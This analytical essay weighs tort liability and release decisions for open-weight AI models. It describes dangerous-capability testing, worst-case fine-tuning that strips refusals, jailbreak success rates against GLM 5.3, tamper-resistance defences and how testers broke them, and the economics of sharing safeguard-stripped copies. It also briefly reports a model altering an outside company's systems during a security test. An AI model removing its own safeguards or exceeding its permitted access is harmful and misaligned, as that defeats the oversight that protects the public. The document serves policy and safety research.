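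Product liability also leads jurors to focus on the wrong questions. In a typical design-defect case, they consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. But nobody designs a model's weights the way an engineer designs a ladder, because an automated process finds them. If the developer's mistake was to test too little, negligence law is simpler, because jurors decide whether the developer tested enough.

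Some courts ask instead whether a product was as safe as its consumers expected. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertiliser in the bomb and lost, partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. An open-weight model may likewise do exactly what a criminal using it wants, but the expectations that matter are those of the victim, who never used the model.

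### Benefits to others and the case against strict liability

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a developer pay for all the harm from a release, though it receives only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the victim. In another example, a university carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is harmed. The university should probably pay, but it is hard to see why the original developer should, unless it had reason to distrust the university.

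As a hypothetical example, suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $5m, be worth $40m to people who use it without paying, and lead to $20m of harm that no reasonable safeguard could prevent. The release would leave society $25m better off. But a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $15m, so it would keep the weights private. Under negligence, a court could count the $40m benefit to users and find the release reasonable. The developer would then release the weights, and the victims would bear the $20m themselves.

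This is a difficulty for Calabresi and Hirschoff's version of the cheapest-avoider test, which places the loss on whoever can best compare the harm with the cost of avoiding it. The developer may know both figures best, but withholding the model costs it only $5m and costs society $45m, so it will make the wrong choice if it follows its own interest. The problem is worse for open-weight models because so much of their value goes to people who never pay the developer. Ramakrishnan mentions benefits such as independent safety research, privacy and competition with the largest companies. He adds that a model with strong hacking skills might help defenders more than attackers, but says the evidence is still unsettled.

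Supporters of strict liability reply that governments should subsidise whatever benefits the public. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work. If the developer kept the grant whether or not it released the model, releasing it would still leave the developer $15m worse off. The government would have to pay for the release itself, or even for particular abilities of the model, and it would need to know what each was worth.

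A narrower rule could impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens. Courts have generally refused to extend such rules from people who use dangerous things to people who sell them, though a legislature could. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. The ability to carry out a cyberattack on a power grid without human help might count as abnormally dangerous, but the same model's ability to find flaws in software also lets engineers fix them.

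His remaining argument concerns disasters that would bankrupt the developer. He describes a company with $5bn of assets whose model might cause $200bn of damage. Spending $10m on safety would cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%, $50m would cut it to 0.5%, and $200m to 0.1%. The company cannot lose more than its $5bn, so under strict liability it would spend $10m, because spending another $40m would reduce its own expected loss by only $25m.

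Negligence can do better than strict liability. If courts require the $50m programme, a company that adopts it escapes liability, so it spends the extra $40m to avoid an expected loss of $50m. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would also encourage the $200m programme, but this doesn't follow from his figures. The company would have to spend an extra $190m to avoid the same $50m loss, so it would do better to spend $10m and risk bankruptcy. Yet the $200m programme is the best one for society, since it reduces the expected damage from $2bn to $200m. For harm on this scale, negligence therefore still leaves the developer taking too little care.

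### Why liability may discourage developers from looking for risks

A developer that tests its model for dangers creates a record of what it found. If the model later hurts somebody, the victim's lawyers can use that record to show that the model was capable of the harm and that the developer knew. Proof of that knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment. Ramakrishnan compares this with lawsuits over toxic chemicals, where companies have had reasons not to study their own products. Regulators can force a chemical company to run tests, but AI developers face much weaker requirements, and governments rely on those developers to find out what their models can do.

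Strict liability would not solve the problem, because victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, so a developer would still have reason to avoid producing evidence. Open release makes causation harder to prove. A hosted service can keep records of what its users did, while the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which downloaded model the attacker used. A developer that worries only about paying damages might therefore prefer open release. Under negligence, it also has to consider that a court might find open release careless.

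Testing can help a defendant too. When the parents of a teenager who killed himself sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, the company argued in its defence that it had tested the model thoroughly before release. Ramakrishnan does not measure whether the fear of creating evidence outweighs the value of having a defence, and the balance probably differs between companies. Liability might lead a cautious company to test more, but a company that already suspects a serious problem has more reason to avoid testing.

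He suggests legislatures could increase damages when a developer failed to investigate a harm or to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired evaluators could be personally liable. He doubts these measures would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before anyone gets hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that such regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better tool. He changed his position because models had begun to show dangerous abilities.

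### Whether open source deserves special treatment

Many supporters of open models want more protection than negligence law gives. R Street's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends liability shields that vary with risk, and AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that proposed restrictions would discourage development of the most capable open models.

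Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that the case for an exemption revives charitable immunity, a discredited idea that once protected charities from negligence claims. A generous motive and a large public benefit do not remove the usual reasons for requiring care. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, compared donated software with donated food and blood. Judges traditionally gave donors no special treatment if the food made somebody ill, though legislatures later gave donors limited protection.

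This is compatible with Ramakrishnan's view that benefits to others should count. Those benefits can affect how much care is reasonable, but they don't remove the duty to take care. A court might accept that a free model for medical researchers was worth some risk of misuse, and still find the developer negligent for skipping a cheap test.

A strict version of this position would be hard on amateurs. Choi says negligence law would hold an unpaid hobbyist to the same standard as a paid expert, as it does with new drivers and racing drivers. The hobbyist would have to know the techniques any reasonable model builder knows, but not the latest research.

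Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also wants the same legal standards for open and closed developers. Atkinson used to be a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models, and most of his legal argument is about copyright and privacy. He would allow one exemption, for scientific research, with four conditions:

- The developer must be a nonprofit.
- Its main purpose must be research and not product development.
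- Its licence must forbid commercial use and require people to share adaptations on the same terms.
- Only verified researchers at nonprofits may have access.

Under the last condition, the exemption would not protect any model whose weights anyone may download. It would encourage developers to share models with selected researchers, which preserves some of the scientific benefit and lets them keep more control.

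Dries Buytaert, who wrote *Responsibility follows control*, is more sympathetic to open release. He compares open-weight models with Drupal, his free software project. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, and the project does not share that responsibility merely because they used its code. The project does control how it handles security flaws, so it prepares a fix in private and then tells every site owner to upgrade. Similarly, an AI developer controls how it tests a model and whether it releases it. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

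The comparison with free software works best for accidents. A site owner wants the security fix and will usually install it, as will a hospital that runs an open-weight model. A fraudster who has removed a model's safeguards has no reason to install an update that restores them, so the developer's care before release matters much more for deliberate misuse. Choi would also dispute the starting point, because he thinks people who donate ordinary software should be liable for carelessness too.

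Another of Buytaert's comparisons supports holding developers responsible for some misuse. In many American states, he notes, a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts somebody. The bar can't control how the customer drives, but it can refuse to serve another drink. However, the bartender can see that the customer is drunk, while a developer that publishes weights never sees the people who download them. Before release, the developer can examine only the model.

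## The developer's decision to test, delay or withhold a release

After training a model, a developer can publish the weights at once, give selected partners access first, wait a few months, or keep the weights private. Keeping them private is its strongest precaution because people can't misuse weights they don't have, but the developer has to weigh the harm this would prevent against the loss of beneficial uses. To do that, it needs to know what the model can do, how much more dangerous skilled users could make it by modifying it, and what people can already do with other models.

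### Measuring dangerous abilities

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two ways the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models' hacking ability. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at levels from novice to expert. The second lets models attack simulated computer networks. One of these has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. When a model gets stuck partway, the testers can't always tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The difference matters because a criminal using the model could supply the plan.

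Such a test is cheap to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 from China's Zhipu AI, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so ten attempts with any of them cost less than $1,000. Designing a realistic network takes far more money and expertise, but testers can reuse it for the next model. Under the Hand formula, a company about to publish a capable model would struggle to justify skipping such a test. The results need careful interpretation because AISI's networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack.

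Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights, and outsiders have tested several other open-weight models released in 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM 5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Zhipu AI released the next version, GLM 5.3, in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM 5.3 later completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

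Irregular's results could help defenders prepare, but they came too late to affect Zhipu's decision. Governments examined Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service first and planned to release the weights at the end of July. NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

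### What a skilled modifier could add

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that developers had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. That rate is a poor guide to how the model will behave after someone fine-tunes it.

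They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it further. First they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they built two specialist versions. For biology, they trained the model to search the web and to answer questions from several datasets, including one of laboratory instructions containing deliberate mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a small system to find hidden text.

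The researchers compared these versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models. They also compared the biology version with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

The biology version scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four in-house tests and one point above it on the fourth. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

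The hacking version of gpt-oss performed hardly better than the original. Neither it nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but making them against a live system would probably attract attention.

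OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered versions did not reach High capability, according to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. OpenAI judged that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them much.

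The study may have underestimated what a determined attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because the training data was small and the researchers used fairly simple tools. It also exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add to rival open models, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models as an attacker could. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some results were too noisy to distinguish similar models.

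OpenAI was judging its own product, though SecureBio helped with some of the tests. The method is still a sensible one for other developers to copy because it measures how dangerous a model is after somebody removes its refusals. It costs much more than AISI's tests, since the developer has to pay for training as well as testing. Large companies can afford that but most universities can't, which is a reason to require it only for models that already score highly on cheaper tests.

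### Marginal risk and how far open models lag

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. A developer should weigh this risk against the losses from withholding the model, for the same reason that a court should ask what each precaution adds to the others. If a fraudster could do the same damage with a model that is already public, keeping a second one private would not prevent that damage.

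Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Raschka found the date when a public closed model first reached each open model's score on an index of general ability. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot released the weights, and by 3 December that lead had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Epoch AI's collection of its research findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an average lag of four months in general ability and a longer one in hacking.

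| Estimate | Ability | Open models measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM 5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so on its own tests open models were catching up. Epoch AI's later figure does not show that they have fallen behind again, because the two groups use different tests, and the choice of test can change the measured gap considerably. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can train on public tests, deliberately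 or not.

These estimates compare open models with closed ones, but the marginal risk of releasing an open model depends more on how it compares with other open models. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index when it came out in December, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a month earlier, had scored 337. Amazon could reasonably argue that Ergo added little to what a criminal could already download, provided that it wasn't unusually good at something dangerous. Moonshot could not have made that argument when it released K3.1 Pro, because no open model matched it at the time.

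A closed model is harder to misuse than an open one of similar ability, so pointing to closed models would have been a weak argument for Moonshot to make. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on the Claude models they tested. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. A developer that counts closed models as already available to criminals will therefore underestimate the risk its own release adds.

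GLM 5.3 is a useful test of how much harm follows when an open model moves ahead of other models. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used it to study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. GLM 5.3 used these fixes to develop attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per release. A user who only opened the attacker's web page could have had files stolen from their computer.

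*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's claim from earlier in the autumn that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM 5.3's weights came out. By the end of October, after a wave of serious software flaws had come to light, he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He points out that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to plant it on a website that people will visit. A high score on a hacking test shows that a model could contribute to harm but not how much harm will follow, and a developer needs some estimate of both.

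### When each developer points to the others

Developers can each reason correctly about the marginal risk of their own release and still produce a bad result for everyone. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and criminals will do $50m of damage if either publishes. Each can say that withholding its own model would prevent nothing, because the other is about to publish. Both then publish, and the damage follows, although they could have prevented it if both had withheld their models.

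In Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's terms, the two decisions to withhold are complements, because neither prevents any harm unless the other developer withholds too. A court looking for a single cheapest avoider would excuse both developers. American courts have faced this problem in cases where two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house. They have generally held each person liable, even if either fire alone would have destroyed the house.

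Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied similar reasoning to a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic had restricted the model to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. By June, Uren thought open models had advanced so far that nobody could keep such abilities from criminals.

But Fasano and colleagues say defenders used the restricted model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had anything comparable. Even if rivals catch up within months, holding a model back can give defenders time to fix such flaws.

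Small steps cause a similar problem. Suppose a model becomes seriously dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and the best open model scores 60. A developer that publishes a model scoring 63 adds little risk, and so does the next one at 66. After seven such releases, the best open model scores 81, though no developer has made a large jump. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their own study and recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

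A regulator could set a fixed limit on dangerous abilities and require a developer whose model exceeds it to justify release, even if rivals are close behind. It could also let developers compare their models only with those already released, so that two companies could not each justify release by citing the other's plans. The first company to release a model with a dangerous ability would then face more legal risk than the second. This would encourage companies to wait, but only those within the regulator's jurisdiction.

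### What the public loses when a developer withholds

When a developer withholds a model, the public loses whatever people would have done with the weights. An August 2025 article in AI Frontiers argued for openness by default, on the grounds that keeping the best models private would leave everyone dependent on a few large companies. By then, developers had shared about 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama models. Many people evidently wanted to adapt a model for themselves, although these counts don't show how many of the derivatives were useful.

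A developer that withholds the weights can preserve some of the benefits of release by selling access to the model. Customers can still use the model and may be able to fine-tune it, but they lose the privacy of running it themselves, and the developer can change or withdraw the model they rely on. Researchers cannot study its internal workings, which AISI says it needs to do for some of its own safety research.

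Withholding a model's weights also reduces competition. Any company with suitable hardware can offer an open model as a service, which makes it harder for one seller to raise the price. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, the open model GLM 5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open, cost $0.28 on tasks for which Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

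Withholding a release also deprives defenders of a tool. Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to strengthen its systems after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into them, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Engineers at the web-hosting company Vercel had used GLM 5.3 to look for bugs, and the company's chief executive expected the model's low cost to help security work.

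Developers have to account for other models when they estimate these losses, just as they do when they estimate the harm. If a criminal can switch to an equally good open model, so can a hospital. A company can't fairly claim that its release will add almost no danger because similar models exist and also claim credit for all the good that people will do with it. Sometimes the alternatives do suit criminals better than legitimate users. For example, a bank that won't use a Chinese model for political reasons may gain a lot from Ergo, while a fraudster who is happy to use Kimi gains almost nothing.

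Supporters and critics of open release also disagree about what to do when the evidence is weak. The AI Frontiers essay argues for allowing powerful open models unless evidence shows with confidence that they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. These measures include bank checks on transactions, better software security and controls on the ingredients for dangerous weapons. The essay compares restrictions on AI with restrictions on speech or electricity, which people would not accept on the basis of speculation.

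Critics can reply that a developer can end an unnecessary delay by releasing the model later, but can't undo a dangerous release. This favours waiting when further tests would settle an important question. It supports waiting indefinitely less strongly, because each month of delay also has downsides. The essay's claim that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages" is also out of date for hacking, given what GLM 5.3 can do.

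### Staging or delaying a release

A developer that finds a serious risk can delay a release rather than cancel it. When Zhipu AI announced GLM 5.3 in mid-August 2026, it gave access to selected security partners and promised full access in two weeks. It acknowledged that the model's abilities could help attackers as well as defenders. Moonshot likewise set a deadline for publishing K3.1 Pro's weights when it launched the hosted version.

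Staging a release gives outsiders time to test the model and defenders time to fix flaws. It works as a safety check only if the developer is willing to change its plans. Two weeks may be enough to find an obvious problem, but that leaves little time to retrain the model. A company that has publicly promised a release date will also be embarrassed to miss it.

The value of a longer delay depends on how quickly defenders can prepare and how soon a rival will publish something similar. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model could exploit flaws that defenders need four months to fix, and that criminals would use it to do $20m of damage a month until the flaws are fixed. If the developer publishes now, the damage will total $80m. If it waits three months, criminals will have only one month left, so the delay will prevent $60m of damage. If the delay costs legitimate users $12m a month,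 or $36m in total, society gains $24m.

If a rival publishes an equally capable model after one month, criminals can use that model instead, so the same three-month delay prevents only $20m of damage. Legitimate users can switch too, which reduces their loss to $12m. Society still gains $8m, all of it in the first month, because further waiting achieves nothing once the rival has published.

The developer could lose far more than the $12m that its delay costs the public if customers switch to the rival and stay there. The commercial pressure to publish first grows as a rival gets closer to publishing, even when a short delay would still do some good. Unless the developer would have to pay for part of the damage, it has little financial reason to wait.

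### Whether governments should test open models before release

Even the AI Frontiers essay suggests that governments could require developers of the most capable models to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with bodies such as AISI and CAISI, and record why they decided to publish. These duties would give a court evidence of whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and would reduce the advantage a company gains by not looking for problems, though they would not in themselves prevent a release.

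The United States set up a voluntary review of new AI models in 2026, but it apparently left out open-weight ones. In August, MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributed the exclusion partly to a campaign led by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. Both had been fighting proposals to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from safety reviews.

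MacCarthy points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a security test because a contractor had set up the test incorrectly. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it would make no sense to test the new version less thoroughly just because anyone could download it.

One objection is that the government learns little from reviewing the original model, because criminals will remove the safeguards anyway. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove the safeguards of closed models too. OpenAI's study suggests a better answer, which is to remove the safeguards before testing the model.

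The government still tested open models separately, despite the exclusion. CAISI published an assessment of GLM 5.3 on 17 September, weeks after the weights became public. MacCarthy would go further and ban models that fail a review before release. He thinks the US could enforce a ban against companies that distribute or run the models, such as Hugging Face and Amazon, but would need China's cooperation to deal with those beyond its reach.

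## Safeguards trained into the weights

A developer that finds a dangerous ability during testing can release the model unchanged, keep the weights private, or try to change the model so that the ability stays out of reach after release. If it changes the model, every downloaded copy includes the protection, so nobody has to find or sue the people who hold them. Whether this is worth doing depends on how hard the change is to reverse and what the developer and ordinary users give up for it.

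### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples to follow instructions and decline dangerous ones. This refusal training changes how the model answers a request for malicious software, but the knowledge needed to write the software stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that calls fine-tuned behaviour a "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change. Someone who wants to remove the refusals therefore only has to reverse the last and smallest part of the model's training, without teaching it anything new.

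In each step of fine-tuning, a computer runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. It also cites a finding by AISI that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

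Published experiments mostly use models much smaller than the leading ones. The largest models in the studies described here have about 70 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 40 times as many. Fine-tuning it would need many data-centre chips at once, so removing its refusals would cost more than the amounts given here, though still a tiny fraction of what it cost to train the model.

### Training a model against simulated tampering

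One response is to attack the model during training and teach it to withstand the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, called their version Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. It works as follows:

1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles its knowledge of dangerous biology.
2. Simulate a modifier who fine-tunes the model to recover that knowledge.
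3. Measure how much dangerous knowledge the model shows after the simulated attack.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the attack would have recovered less, while keeping the model's performance on harmless text.
5. Repeat with other attacks, several hundred times in all.

The training looks for weights that make this sum as small as possible:

a × D + b × U

D is the average amount of dangerous knowledge that remains after a simulated attack. U is the damage to the model's ordinary performance. The developer chooses a and b to set how much ordinary performance it will give up for more resistance to attacks. For biology and hacking, Tamirisa and colleagues set a to 4 and b to 1.

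The researchers applied TAR to an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, then attacked the result in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. They measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. It covers expert knowledge that is close to weapons work but not itself hazardous.

| Subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Points lost on general knowledge |
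|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 |

Models with the four other defences that Tamirisa and colleagues tested scored between 61% and 66% in biology after the same attacks, so TAR looked like a large advance. It did much less to protect refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time against a TAR model and 73% against one with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledged that some cheap fine-tuning still worked against TAR.

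### What later tests found

Within months, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), at Princeton and Google, repeated the tests in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes in the test could reverse the result for both TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise. They ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with slight random differences between runs. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported two of these attacks as complete failures. In each attack's most successful run, the biology score rose above 60%, close to that of the undefended model.

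The table above reports averages, but a criminal can keep trying and use only the best result. A defence that usually works may therefore give little protection against a persistent attacker.

The format of the test questions also affected the results. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in their standard format, which suggested that it had lost the knowledge. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format, it scored above 45%. A corrected version no longer had this weakness, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74% for the original Llama model. It also complied with more harmful requests on other subjects than the original did.

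Researchers have proposed dozens more methods since these early ones, and two benchmarks from 2026 compare some of them under the same conditions. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. They rated the answers from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly they met harmful requests. Every model, defended or not, ended above 0.74. A convincing answer isn't always correct, so the rating shows that the safeguards failed but not how much the answers would help a criminal.

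*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measured whether a model stays both safe and useful while somebody tampers with it. At regular points during 500 steps of fine-tuning, it multiplied a score for safety by a score for general ability, so a model that answers every question with nonsense scores close to zero even though it is perfectly safe. TAR came last of 11 models for this reason, with an average of 0.92 for safety and 0.14 for ability. The best of the defended Llama models used latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal calculations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. It scored 0.321 overall, against 0.316 for an undefended Llama model. Each test had only 100 questions, so a gap that small is weak evidence that the defence helped.

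Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern across the field. Those who propose defences often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps of hostile fine-tuning, but independent testers have generally broken such defences within several hundred steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) sets out theoretical limits on defences that try to slow a modifier's training, and suggests that researchers look to cryptography or new model designs instead. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even a model that resisted all fine-tuning would not be secure, because people who run it themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal calculations, which takes fewer resources than fine-tuning and leaves the weights unchanged.

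### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Someone modifying a model can easily recover knowledge it still holds, but adding knowledge it never had should be harder. O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI, Oxford and the nonprofit EleutherAI, tested this by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words and parts of words. Some were trained on all the text, and others on a version without material related to biological threats.

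The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a second check. In the second stage, a small language model removes the remaining documents that it classifies as dangerous rather than ordinary biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged by the word list, about 8% of the total.

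The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly disabled a leading rival defence. O'Brien and colleagues ran these tests on their own models, and after what happened to TAR, outsiders should repeat them before anyone relies on the exact figures.

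The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. Assuming each chip rents for $3 an hour, that comes to about $100. At the same rate, the filtering cost about $8,600, for a day and a half on 80 chips. The attacker's main difficulty is finding good training data. The WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues think a useful set of dangerous training data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. They say nobody yet knows how good the data would have to be.

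### What filtering cannot do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking, a second defence that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this in the unaltered model. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

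O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. That is true of a single fact, but a novice may not know which papers to look for or how to combine them. Human experts search the literature better than novices do, and models that have the relevant knowledge may likewise search better than models that lack it. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that compared how well large models search with and without that knowledge.

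Filtering also seems to protect more against biological attacks than against fraud or harassment. A developer can remove the precise facts needed to build a biological weapon because they appear in a small share of documents, but writing a threatening message or a convincing email from a fake bank takes no rare facts. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to misuse than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model has to recognise abuse to decline it.

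Hacking lies somewhere between the two. It takes specialist knowledge, but much of that is also ordinary programming knowledge. Casper and colleagues list separating attack from defence as an unsolved problem. When Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, the model kept most of its hacking skill.

Data filtering does not always work, even in biology. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had little effect, and another study found the same for some narrow scientific topics. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small and weak by current standards. A much larger model might need stricter filtering if it can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

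### When a breakable safeguard is worth buying

A safeguard can be useful even if experts can remove it, because it will deter a rational abuser if removing it costs more than they expect to gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people would each gain $300 by misusing a model and do $2,000 of harm to others. If removing the refusals costs $20, all of them will do it, and the harm will total $2m. If a better safeguard raises that cost to $500, none of them will. Even if this safeguard costs the developer $100,000 and deprives legitimate users of $400,000 worth of useful ability, society gains $1.5m.

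This assumes that each abuser has to remove the safeguard separately. With open weights, one person can remove it and share the altered model, and the other 999 then pay almost nothing. That person might share it for fun or for money. A seller who spent $500 could take in nearly $10,000 by selling copies at $10 each. To discourage such a seller, removing the safeguard would have to cost more than all the customers together would pay, which could be as much as $300,000.

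A developer can spread the cost of a safeguard over every copy of the model, but abusers can also share the cost of breaking it. If 1,000 people use the broken copy, the $500 spent to break the safeguard comes to 50 cents each.

A safeguard can still pay for itself by delaying the first altered copy that works well. Suppose the $2m of harm would occur evenly over two years, after which better models make this one irrelevant.

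| When an altered copy becomes easy to find | Harm prevented | Cost of the safeguard | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $0 | $0.5m | –$0.5m |
| After six months | $0.5m | $0.5m | $0 |
| After one year | $1.0m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Never | $2.0m | $0.5m | $1.5m |

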